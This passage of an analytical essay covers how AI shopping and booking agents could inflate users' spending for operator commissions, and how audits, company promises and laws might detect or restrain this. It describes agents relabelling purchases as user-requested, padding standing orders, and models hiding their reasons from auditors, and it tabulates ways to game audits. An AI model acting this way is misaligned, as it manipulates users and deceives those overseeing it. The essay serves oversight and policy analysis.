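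An auditor could calculate similar ratios for an AI agent that shops. Guo and colleagues note that Amazon's Alexa for Shopping already fills carts automatically and makes routine purchases, so such a system should have records of what it bought. The auditor would also need to know who first suggested each purchase. Suppose a user sets a monthly budget of $600 and the operator earns 4% of everything the agent buys.

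| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases the user asked for | $450 | $430 |
| Purchases the agent proposed unprompted | $50 | $270 |
| Total | $500 | $700 |
| Share the agent proposed | 10% | 39% |
| Operator's fees | $20 | $28 |
| Fees as a share of the budget | 3.3% | 4.7% |

The share the agent proposed has almost quadrupled, and the user is now over budget. That is a good reason to look at the account, but it doesn't prove that the agent inflated demand. The user may have had a baby in May and been glad that the agent proposed nappies.

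The fee ratio is less informative for a shopping agent than for a broker. A broker's client loses roughly what the trades cost, so the cost-to-equity ratio measures much of the harm. The shopping agent's fees rose by only $8 a month while the user's spending rose by $200. An auditor who applied the 20% guideline to fees would find nothing wrong.

No one has decades of legal cases to show what share of unprompted purchases is too high. The best available comparison might be the share among similar users of an agent whose operator earns nothing from sales.

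In FINRA's *Excessive Trading*, a FINRA enforcement official describes how brokers have learned to avoid alerts. Some keep their trading just below the level that triggers an alert. Some trade heavily in only one or two accounts, choose clients who are unlikely to notice, and move on to other clients before anyone notices. Others trade products with higher commissions, so they need fewer trades.

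An AI agent could do all of this, and it could also change who appears to have made the request. If it asks "Shall I look for a case for your new phone?" and the user says yes, the records may list the purchase as one the user requested. An agent could also inflate standing orders. If it delivers coffee every 25 days instead of every 30, it sells 20% more coffee, all under an instruction the user gave.

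### What people wanted before and what they regret

Auditors can ask people what they want before the agent speaks to them. For example, a couple might write down that they plan to spend seven nights in Lisbon and about €1,050 on the hotel, and the auditor later checks what they booked. A longer stay isn't enough to show inflation, since they may have learned about nearby Sintra and decided to visit. The auditor should therefore assign some couples to the ordinary agent and others to one with no stake in the booking. If couples who planned seven nights book an average of 8.1 with the ordinary agent and 7.4 with the other, the ordinary agent added an average of 0.7 nights.

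Writing a plan down may make people stick to it, in which case the audit would underestimate the agent's influence. The audit also misses wants that the agent created before the auditor asked. For example, a couple who have read the agent's cheerful remarks about cruises all spring may sincerely write in June that they want one. An operator could exploit this by asking for users' plans only after the agent had started making suggestions.

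Some regretted purchases show up later as returns or cancellations. Fang and colleagues followed orders for a year and found that returns fell by 3.9% when AI wrote product descriptions and by 11.4% when it wrote marketing messages. This is some evidence that the AI wasn't persuading people to buy things they later regretted. But the average basket in the product-description experiment was under $12, and many people wouldn't bother to send that back to a foreign seller, so returns may understate dissatisfaction, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. An operator could also reduce returns and cancellations by making returns more difficult or by favouring non-refundable bookings.

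A stronger test is for the auditor to offer free cancellation to a random sample of recent buyers, and to tell half of them that the agent proposed the purchase and how much its operator earned from it. If 4% of the uninformed buyers cancel and 9% of the informed ones do, the disclosure changed the minds of five in every hundred. Some e-book readers in Salvi and colleagues' study changed their minds in the same way.

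Like any test based on telling people where a want came from, this one can reject useful wants and miss unwelcome ones. The operator can also influence the result if it writes the notice. For example, a line about "partner relationships" at the bottom of an email would probably lead to few cancellations.

### Inspecting the model and its training

An auditor with access to the company can look for causes of inflated demand instead of the inflation itself. The simplest way is to read the agent's instructions, find out what its training rewarded, and see how the company chose between versions. If the company kept whichever version sold more, the agent could have learned to oversell, but this doesn't show that it did.

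An audit could look inside the model for a hidden objective, such as an internal sign that it is considering the operator's commission while it advises a user. Finding such a sign would be strong evidence, but its absence would be weak reassurance because an agent can inflate demand without considering the commission, like the shopping assistant whose company selected it based on sales.

The auditor can ask the agent which considerations influenced its advice, but whether it answers truthfully may depend on how the audit works. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) let models choose whether to report truthfully what had influenced them. When the payoffs were explicit, the models overwhelmingly hid their reasons if auditors checked in proportion to what the models reported, and overwhelmingly told the truth if the checks didn't depend on the report. Models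 that had to work out the best strategy from a description of the policy chose the truth much less often.

An auditor should also inspect conversations in which an agent admits no commercial influence, because inspecting only those with admissions rewards the agent for admitting nothing. A few random checks may be enough to remove that incentive. In the paper's simulations, guaranteeing a 10% level of auditing regardless of the report's content made truthfulness the best choice in 98.4% of cases.

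An operator could still keep incomplete records or give auditors a different version of the model than customers use, so auditors would need to draw their sample from the running service.

### How the audits compare

Paired tests and test customers are cheap enough to run before every release. A holdout is slow and expensive, but it is the only one of these audits that measures the increase in people's total spending.

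| Audit | What it can catch | What it misses | How an operator could game it | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired messages | Sales talk that wins extra acceptances | Choice of offer, slow persuasion | Pick a larger offer and describe it neutrally | Anyone who can set the agent's instructions |
| Varying the commission | Advice that changes with the fee | Habits learned from training on sales | Leave the fee out of the instructions | Anyone who can set the agent's instructions |
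| Test customers | Suggestions to people who need nothing | Pressure on rare or long-standing users | Recognise test accounts | Anyone who can open accounts |
| Screening conversations | Pushy wording | What users would have bought anyway | Train the agent to pass the screen | Operator |
| Holdout | Extra spending across all shops | Small effects, pressure on both groups | End it early, move the pressure into ordinary answers | Operator with payment records; outsiders on a small scale |
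| Activity ratios | Accounts with unusual activity | Whether the purchases were useful | Stay below the alert, get users to ask | Operator, or a regulator with its records |
| Wants before and after | Plans that grew under the agent's influence | Wants planted earlier | Ask after the suggestions have begun | Operator or outside researchers |
| Returns and cancellations after disclosure | Purchases people regret | Induced purchases that people enjoy | Make returns difficult, write a vague notice | Operator or shop |
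| Inspecting training and model | Rewards for selling more | How much users' spending changed | Keep poor records, supply a different version | Operator, or an inspector with access |

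## Commitments and rules for AI agents, and how similar rules worked for people

An audit can catch an operator whose AI agent inflates demand. An operator can also bind itself beforehand by changing how it earns money, limiting what the agent may do, or letting outsiders see its records.

The stockbroker's formula for hours of calls, (a·m − r)/k, shows how each commitment would work. With no commitment, the broker makes four hours of calls and adds eight trades. A commitment on pay lowers m, the commission. On a flat fee, m is zero, so the calls stop. A commitment on conduct lowers a, the number of trades each hour of calls produces. If the firm bans the most effective sales talk and a falls from two to one, the broker makes one hour of calls and adds one trade. A commitment to openness raises r, the business the broker loses when clients notice the pressure. If r doubles to $40, the broker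 makes two hours of calls and adds four trades.

### Pay, conduct and openness

Suppose an operator earns a 4% commission when a user buys $100 running shoes. If it passes the whole $4 back to the user, it earns the same whether or not the user buys the shoes, but if it keeps even $1, it gains from the sale. An auditor can check a promise to pass commissions back by reading the operator's contracts with shops and comparing the commissions it received with what it paid users. Payment in another form, such as a retailer's investment in the operator, is harder to trace to any one recommendation.

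Some commitments on an agent's conduct are much easier to check than others. Testers can pose as customers who need nothing and see whether the agent suggests purchases unprompted, though a strict ban on such suggestions would also stop it from mentioning that a toy needs batteries. A spending limit is even easier to check, because the agent either exceeds it or doesn't. But a $600 limit doesn't stop the agent from persuading someone who would have spent $500 to spend $600.

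Only someone with access to the company can check whether it keeps a promise not to train its agent on revenue or time spent. The promise also has to cover A/B tests, which can favor versions of the agent that sell more even when training doesn't reward sales.

To be transparent, the operator could log who first suggested each purchase, what the agent recommended and what the operator earned. The Reid & Rudiger case showed that a log restrains people only if someone reads it, so an outsider also needs access.

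### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI published five principles for advertising in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), before it sold any ads. The company promises that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers and will always be clearly labelled. It also promises to keep conversations private from advertisers, to "always offer a way to not see ads", including a paid plan without them, and not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

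OpenAI's promise of a plan without ads is easy to test. ChatGPT's $8 Go plan has ads, and the more expensive plans don't. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that free users can also turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

It's much harder to test whether ads influence answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes one system that writes the reply and another that uses a language model to interpret the chat and nominate ads. This separation makes it less likely that a particular advertiser changes a particular answer, but it doesn't rule out training or selecting an answering model that creates more chances to place ads, for example by telling people their stained rugs can't be saved.

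An outsider could ask the same questions from an account with ads and one without, and compare the answers. But if the same model serves both accounts, any sales pressure it learned in training would appear in both sets of answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly argues that users can't audit the answers for bias without access to OpenAI's training data or fine-tuning.

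The promise about time spent has become less prominent and less exact. OpenAI's February statement kept the heading "Long-term value" but didn't mention time under it or in the list of what "will always remain true". OpenAI also left time out when it restated its principles in August. A version of the promise remains in the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI decides which time is beneficial, so an outsider would struggle to prove a breach. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* don't list any change to this commitment.

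The Model Spec also commits OpenAI never to use its hidden instructions to deliberately compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. Anyone who obtained those instructions could check whether OpenAI was keeping this promise. But the promise covers only OpenAI's own products, so it wouldn't apply to the booking assistants that Wu and colleagues tested, which got their instructions from a fictional travel company. OpenAI has released tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec and says that they don't yet follow it fully.

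Other promises were temporary. In February OpenAI said it would not show ads near sensitive topics such as health and politics during the test. By August it was accepting some health and finance ads, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counts four changes to the advertising rules since March. This did not necessarily break the earlier promise, since OpenAI could accept health advertisers without showing their ads beside conversations about health, but it shows how quickly the detailed rules can change.

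In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) expected this when the ads first appeared, noting that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats, objectives and buying models. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay per click or use bidding aimed at results such as purchases, and OpenAI plans to let businesses interact with users in "more native ways". Ads that look less like ads will be harder to keep separate from the answer.

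OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That is weak evidence that the ads do no harm, because most of the e-book readers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment didn't notice the chatbot's persuasion.

### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* rules out advertising in the company's assistant, Claude. Users will see no sponsored links, and Claude's answers will include no product placements that users didn't ask for. Users, not advertisers, should initiate any dealings with other companies.

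Anthropic gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and other causes, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads in a separate box would reward it for keeping people in the conversation, although the most useful conversation might be a short one. The argument concerns demand inflation as well as steering, and it applies even when ads are clearly labelled.

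Anthropic goes too far when it says that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer". It charges developers by the token and sells more expensive plans to heavy users, so it gains from some kinds of extra use. Anthropic also looks forward to Claude making purchases for people, and the statement doesn't rule out a commission on purchases that the user starts. If Anthropic reconsiders its policy, it promises only to be transparent about why.

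Under Claude's constitution, the document that guides its training, Claude should not encourage engagement or reliance that doesn't serve the person's real interests. An auditor could test for obvious failures, such as pleading with a user who says goodbye. But it is often a matter of judgement whether something serves a person's real interests, as it was with OpenAI's commitment about time.

| Promise | Company | What would show a breach | Main difficulty |
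|---|---|---|---|
| A paid plan without ads | OpenAI | No such plan on sale | None |
| Labels on every ad | OpenAI | An unlabelled ad | Outsiders may not know who paid |
| Ads don't influence answers | OpenAI | Answers that change with the advertiser | Pressure learned in training may affect every answer |
| No optimising for revenue or "non-beneficial" time | OpenAI | Training rewards or product tests based on them | Needs inside access, and OpenAI defines the benefit |
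| Trust and user experience before revenue | OpenAI | Almost nothing | Nearly any decision can fit it |
| No ads or unrequested product placements | Anthropic | A sponsored link or paid placement | Outsiders may not know who paid |
| Purchases start with the user | Anthropic | Sales suggestions to test customers | The agent may prompt the request |

Neither company promises to publish what it earns from each recommendation or to give outside auditors access to its training rewards and product tests. Outsiders can still study what appears on the screen. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined on a large scale who sees the ads. Such studies can test promises about ads much better than promises about answers.

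### When governments banned commission

Britain banned commission on new investment advice at the end of 2012. Advisers now have to agree a charge with the client instead of taking payment from the company whose product they recommend. The Netherlands banned commission on mortgages, life insurance and other complex products in 2013, and on investment services a year later.

The British ban seems to have reduced steering. Europe Economics, a consultancy that reviewed the reform for the Financial Conduct Authority in 2014, found that sales had moved away from products that used to pay high commissions. Markets and tax rules were changing too, so the ban may not explain the whole shift.

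After the ban, many British advisers chose to charge a percentage of the money their clients invest, and most did not move to flat fees. They no longer gain from recommending one fund over another, but they still earn more when a client invests more. The same could happen with AI agents, because a ban on payments from shops would still let an operator charge the user a percentage of each purchase.

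Bans on commission can also make advice harder to get. Suppose a financial plan takes eight hours of work at £150 an hour, or £1,200. That is 0.6% of a £200,000 portfolio but 12% of a £10,000 one. With a 3% commission, the richer client would pay £6,000 and the poorer one £300, so the first would help pay for the second's advice. After Britain's ban, many advisers concentrated on wealthier clients. The Financial Advice Market Review, which the Treasury and the regulator published in 2016, concluded that advice was often unaffordable for people with small sums to invest. Dutch banks moved many small investors to cheaper services without personal advice.

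Some of those people may have been better off without the advice they lost, if it was as biased as the advice in Boston. But others will have left their savings in a current account because they had no one to ask.

AI agents should face less of this problem because another conversation costs so little. OpenAI's August figures imply about $1 a year in advertising revenue per weekly ChatGPT user, though only some users see ads. Replacing that revenue with a charge or a subsidy wouldn't be very expensive. If OpenAI reached its goal of $100 billion with the same number of users, each would bring in about $100 a year. Free access would then depend much more on advertising, and the temptation to raise demand would be much greater.

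### Duties of loyalty and sales of annuities

Another approach is to keep commissions but give the agent a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to put the client first. Unusually good evidence on whether this works comes from American annuities, insurance contracts that people mostly buy for retirement income. Brokers sell them on commission, and the commission varies between products.

Only some states' courts hold brokers to a fiduciary duty. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi compared sales on either side of state borders where the rule differs but customers are otherwise similar. Brokers under the duty sold annuities with higher risk-adjusted returns. The researchers conclude that the duty must also have discouraged bad advice directly, because added paperwork and firms going out of business can't explain the whole pattern.

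*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, by Egan, Ge and Tang, examines a federal rule that would have imposed a fiduciary duty on advice about retirement savings. The government adopted the rule in 2016, and an appeals court struck it down in 2018. Sales of expensive variable annuities, whose value depends on investments, fell sharply, and cost had more influence on which annuities brokers sold. Insurers also shifted their offerings toward cheaper annuities, so the rule affected the products as well as the advice.

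These findings are encouraging, but they are mostly about steering. A broker who recommends a better annuity serves the client better only if the client needed an annuity. Sales of expensive annuities fell, which might mean that brokers stopped talking people into annuities or that they sold those people something else, and annuity sales alone can't show which.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

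Disclosure is less burdensome than a duty or a ban, and it leaves the decision to the client. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found a serious problem with it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from people who could examine it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

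Advisers who gained from high estimates exaggerated, and they exaggerated more when the people they advised knew about the conflict of interest. Those people discounted the advice after the disclosure, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they earned less and the advisers earned more.

Suppose an adviser thinks a jar contains $20 and suggests $24, and the participant takes off $1 and guesses $23. After disclosure the adviser suggests $28 and the participant takes off $3. The guess rises to $25, although the participant has become more suspicious. (These numbers are invented.)

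Cain and colleagues offer two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may expect the other person to discount what they say, and raise their suggestion to compensate. They may also feel that a warning entitles them to exaggerate. An AI agent could come to exaggerate more without feeling entitled to. If labels make users more sceptical and the operator keeps whichever version of the agent sells most, it will end up keeping versions that exaggerate enough to overcome that scepticism.

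Each adviser in the experiment dealt with a stranger only once, so the experiment leaves out the fear of losing a client. Disclosure should work better when people can easily act on it, for example by asking an agent with no stake in the sale. It does little for a user who has only one adviser and can't tell how much to discount the advice.

### Which laws could apply

Any duty of loyalty would fall on the company that operates an AI agent, so courts don't need to decide whether software can be loyal. It is harder to decide when the operator becomes the user's agent in law. A court would more readily find that it had if its program booked and paid for a trip than if the program answered a question about Lisbon. Even an operator that is the user's legal agent can usually accept a commission if the user knows about it and consents. The operator would probably argue that users consented through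 its terms of service, and courts would have to decide whether people who never read the terms gave informed consent.

European law comes closer to describing demand inflation. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this leads people to do something they otherwise wouldn't have done and is likely to cause significant harm. The comparison with what people would otherwise have done resembles the flat-fee benchmark, but a needless $20 purchase is hardly significant harm to one person. A regulator would have to argue that small losses across a large group count as significant harm.

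The Digital Services Act, another EU law, forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. Legislators wrote the ban mainly with screens and buttons in mind. It covers services that spread users' content to the public, so it may not cover a private chat. The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative and addictive design more broadly.

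In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive practices, and its endorsement guides call for clear disclosure when an endorser has a financial connection to the seller. An agent that recommends a hotel because the hotel pays it would have trouble complying without disclosing the payment. But disclosure would still allow an agent that earns 10% from every hotel to suggest an extra night.

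Since 2023, British financial firms have had a broader obligation, the Consumer Duty, which requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. The regulator also warns them in its guidance not to exploit customers' biases. The duty would cover an AI agent that sold investments for such a firm, but not one that sold shoes. General consumer law still forbids misleading and aggressive selling, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking that law.

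### Should AI agents owe their users loyalty?

In *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, Owens and Law (2026) argue that AI agents should owe the same duties as human ones. People hand over authority to estate agents, lawyers and financial advisers because the law obliges these agents to act in their clients' interest, and users must place the same trust in an AI agent that spends their money. Owens and Law expect companies to object that nobody understands these systems well enough to guarantee their loyalty, and reply that this, if true, is a reason not to deploy them.

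That reply works well against an operator that claims its agent is too complicated to control, but less well as a general rule, because nobody can guarantee a human adviser's loyalty either. A court can instead ask whether the operator took reasonable care, such as by keeping sales out of the agent's training rewards and auditing the result.

Owens and Law give stronger evidence of steering than of demand inflation. They cite the sponsored flights and payday loans in Wu and colleagues' tests. They also cite Walmart's chief executive, who told investors that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35% more than those who didn't. Owens and Law call that figure "the floor", but shoppers chose whether to use Sparky, so the comparison doesn't show that it caused any of the extra spending.

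In their example, the duty would require an agent to book the cheapest flight that meets the traveller's needs instead of the one that pays its operator most. Such a duty could still leave the agent free to persuade someone to take a trip they hadn't wanted. To restrain demand inflation, it would have to cover the decision whether to buy at all.

Critics can fairly call such a duty vague. A user who asks for help planning a cruise may not want a lecture about savings, and an operator afraid of lawsuits might make its agent ask three times whether the user is sure. Users would often lose too little to justify going to court. A duty also has to be enforced. American estate agents already owe one to their clients, and Barry and colleagues still found signs of steering.

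The annuity studies are good evidence that a general duty has some effect, but they don't show that it is enough without clear rules about pay. A workable policy for AI agents might ban payments that depend on what the user buys, and use the duty for cases the ban doesn't cover. An operator that wanted to keep its commission could be required to show that its agent gives the same advice as a version with no stake in the sale. An auditor could use that comparison to measure the agent's loyalty.

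### Whether competition could do the job

Users might not need a legal duty if they could choose an agent that compares sellers and remembers which ones exaggerate. In *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulated such a market with language models, using product data and shopping histories from Amazon. The user's agent sent each request to several platforms, ranked their offers and showed the user a shortlist. The researchers tracked one especially suitable item, which the real customer had bought and rated highly.

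That item came up for consideration about a fifth of the time when the shopper had to choose a platform first, and nearly nine times in ten when the agent asked every platform. But adding more platforms made the item less likely to reach the shortlist or to sell, because more offers competed for the same few places.

Platforms that described their products in selectively positive language made a third of the offers but at first won 73–78% of the top places. When the agent kept a record of whether each platform's earlier claims had matched the user's experience, these platforms' share of the top places fell to 36–41%, and users bought the suitable item more often.

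Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, analyse the same idea mathematically. An item's true value r to the user lies between 0 and 1, and the platform reports

A = r + λ(1 − r)

where λ is how much it exaggerates. With λ = 0.5, an item worth 0.6 gets a report of 0.8. If agents take reports at face value, no platform gains by being more honest once all the others claim the maximum, and the agent is left choosing at random.

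An agent that keeps records subtracts a correction from each report. After each purchase, it moves the correction part of the way towards the exaggeration it has just discovered. If it moves a fifth of the way each time, the correction for this platform is 0.04 after one purchase, 0.13 after five and 0.18 after ten, close to the platform's full exaggeration of 0.2.

Learning this way can leave the user worse off, because the agent learns an item's true value only if the user buys it. Suppose a user's usual platform offers items worth 0.6, a new one offers items worth 1, and 14 others offer items worth nothing, but all 16 claim the maximum. If the agent starts with no records, Zheng and colleagues' result implies that the user gets an average value of at most 0.2 from the first eight purchases, compared with 0.6 from staying with the usual platform.

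In the larger simulation, users were slightly better off on average after 4,096 rounds than if they had stayed with one platform, but about a third were worse off. In a market based on Amazon products, the records reduced the harm from exaggeration, but users did not clearly do better than by staying with one platform. It is unclear how many real purchases 4,096 rounds represent, but most people buy products like musical instruments far less often than that.

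Both studies assume that the user's agent is loyal, so they show how it can restrain sellers but not how to restrain the agent itself. We also learn little from them about how much people buy. In Zheng and colleagues' study, users take exactly one item in every round. Hong and colleagues let shoppers decline to buy, but their study is about whether shoppers find the right item.

Records of satisfaction would also miss inflated wants when people enjoy the result. If a platform promises the couple ten wonderful nights in Lisbon and they love all ten, the agent will record only that the platform told the truth.

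Competition between agents has a similar weakness. A user can leave an agent that is rude or expensive, but an agent that suggests more things to buy may seem more helpful. Anthropic evidently hopes that having no ads will attract people, and it may attract those who already worry about commercial influence. Judging by Inderst and Ottaviani's model, trusting customers will probably remain the profitable ones. An agent that has learned a user's habits over several years is also harder to leave than a shop.

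Competition could help more if people used a second agent only to question the first. Before paying for ten nights, the couple could give their plans to an agent that earns nothing from the booking and ask whether seven would be enough. This applies the old separation of doctors from pharmacies to AI agents. The couple would still have to think of asking for a second opinion, but one from an AI agent could cost a few cents, while one from a human planner might cost more than the extra nights.
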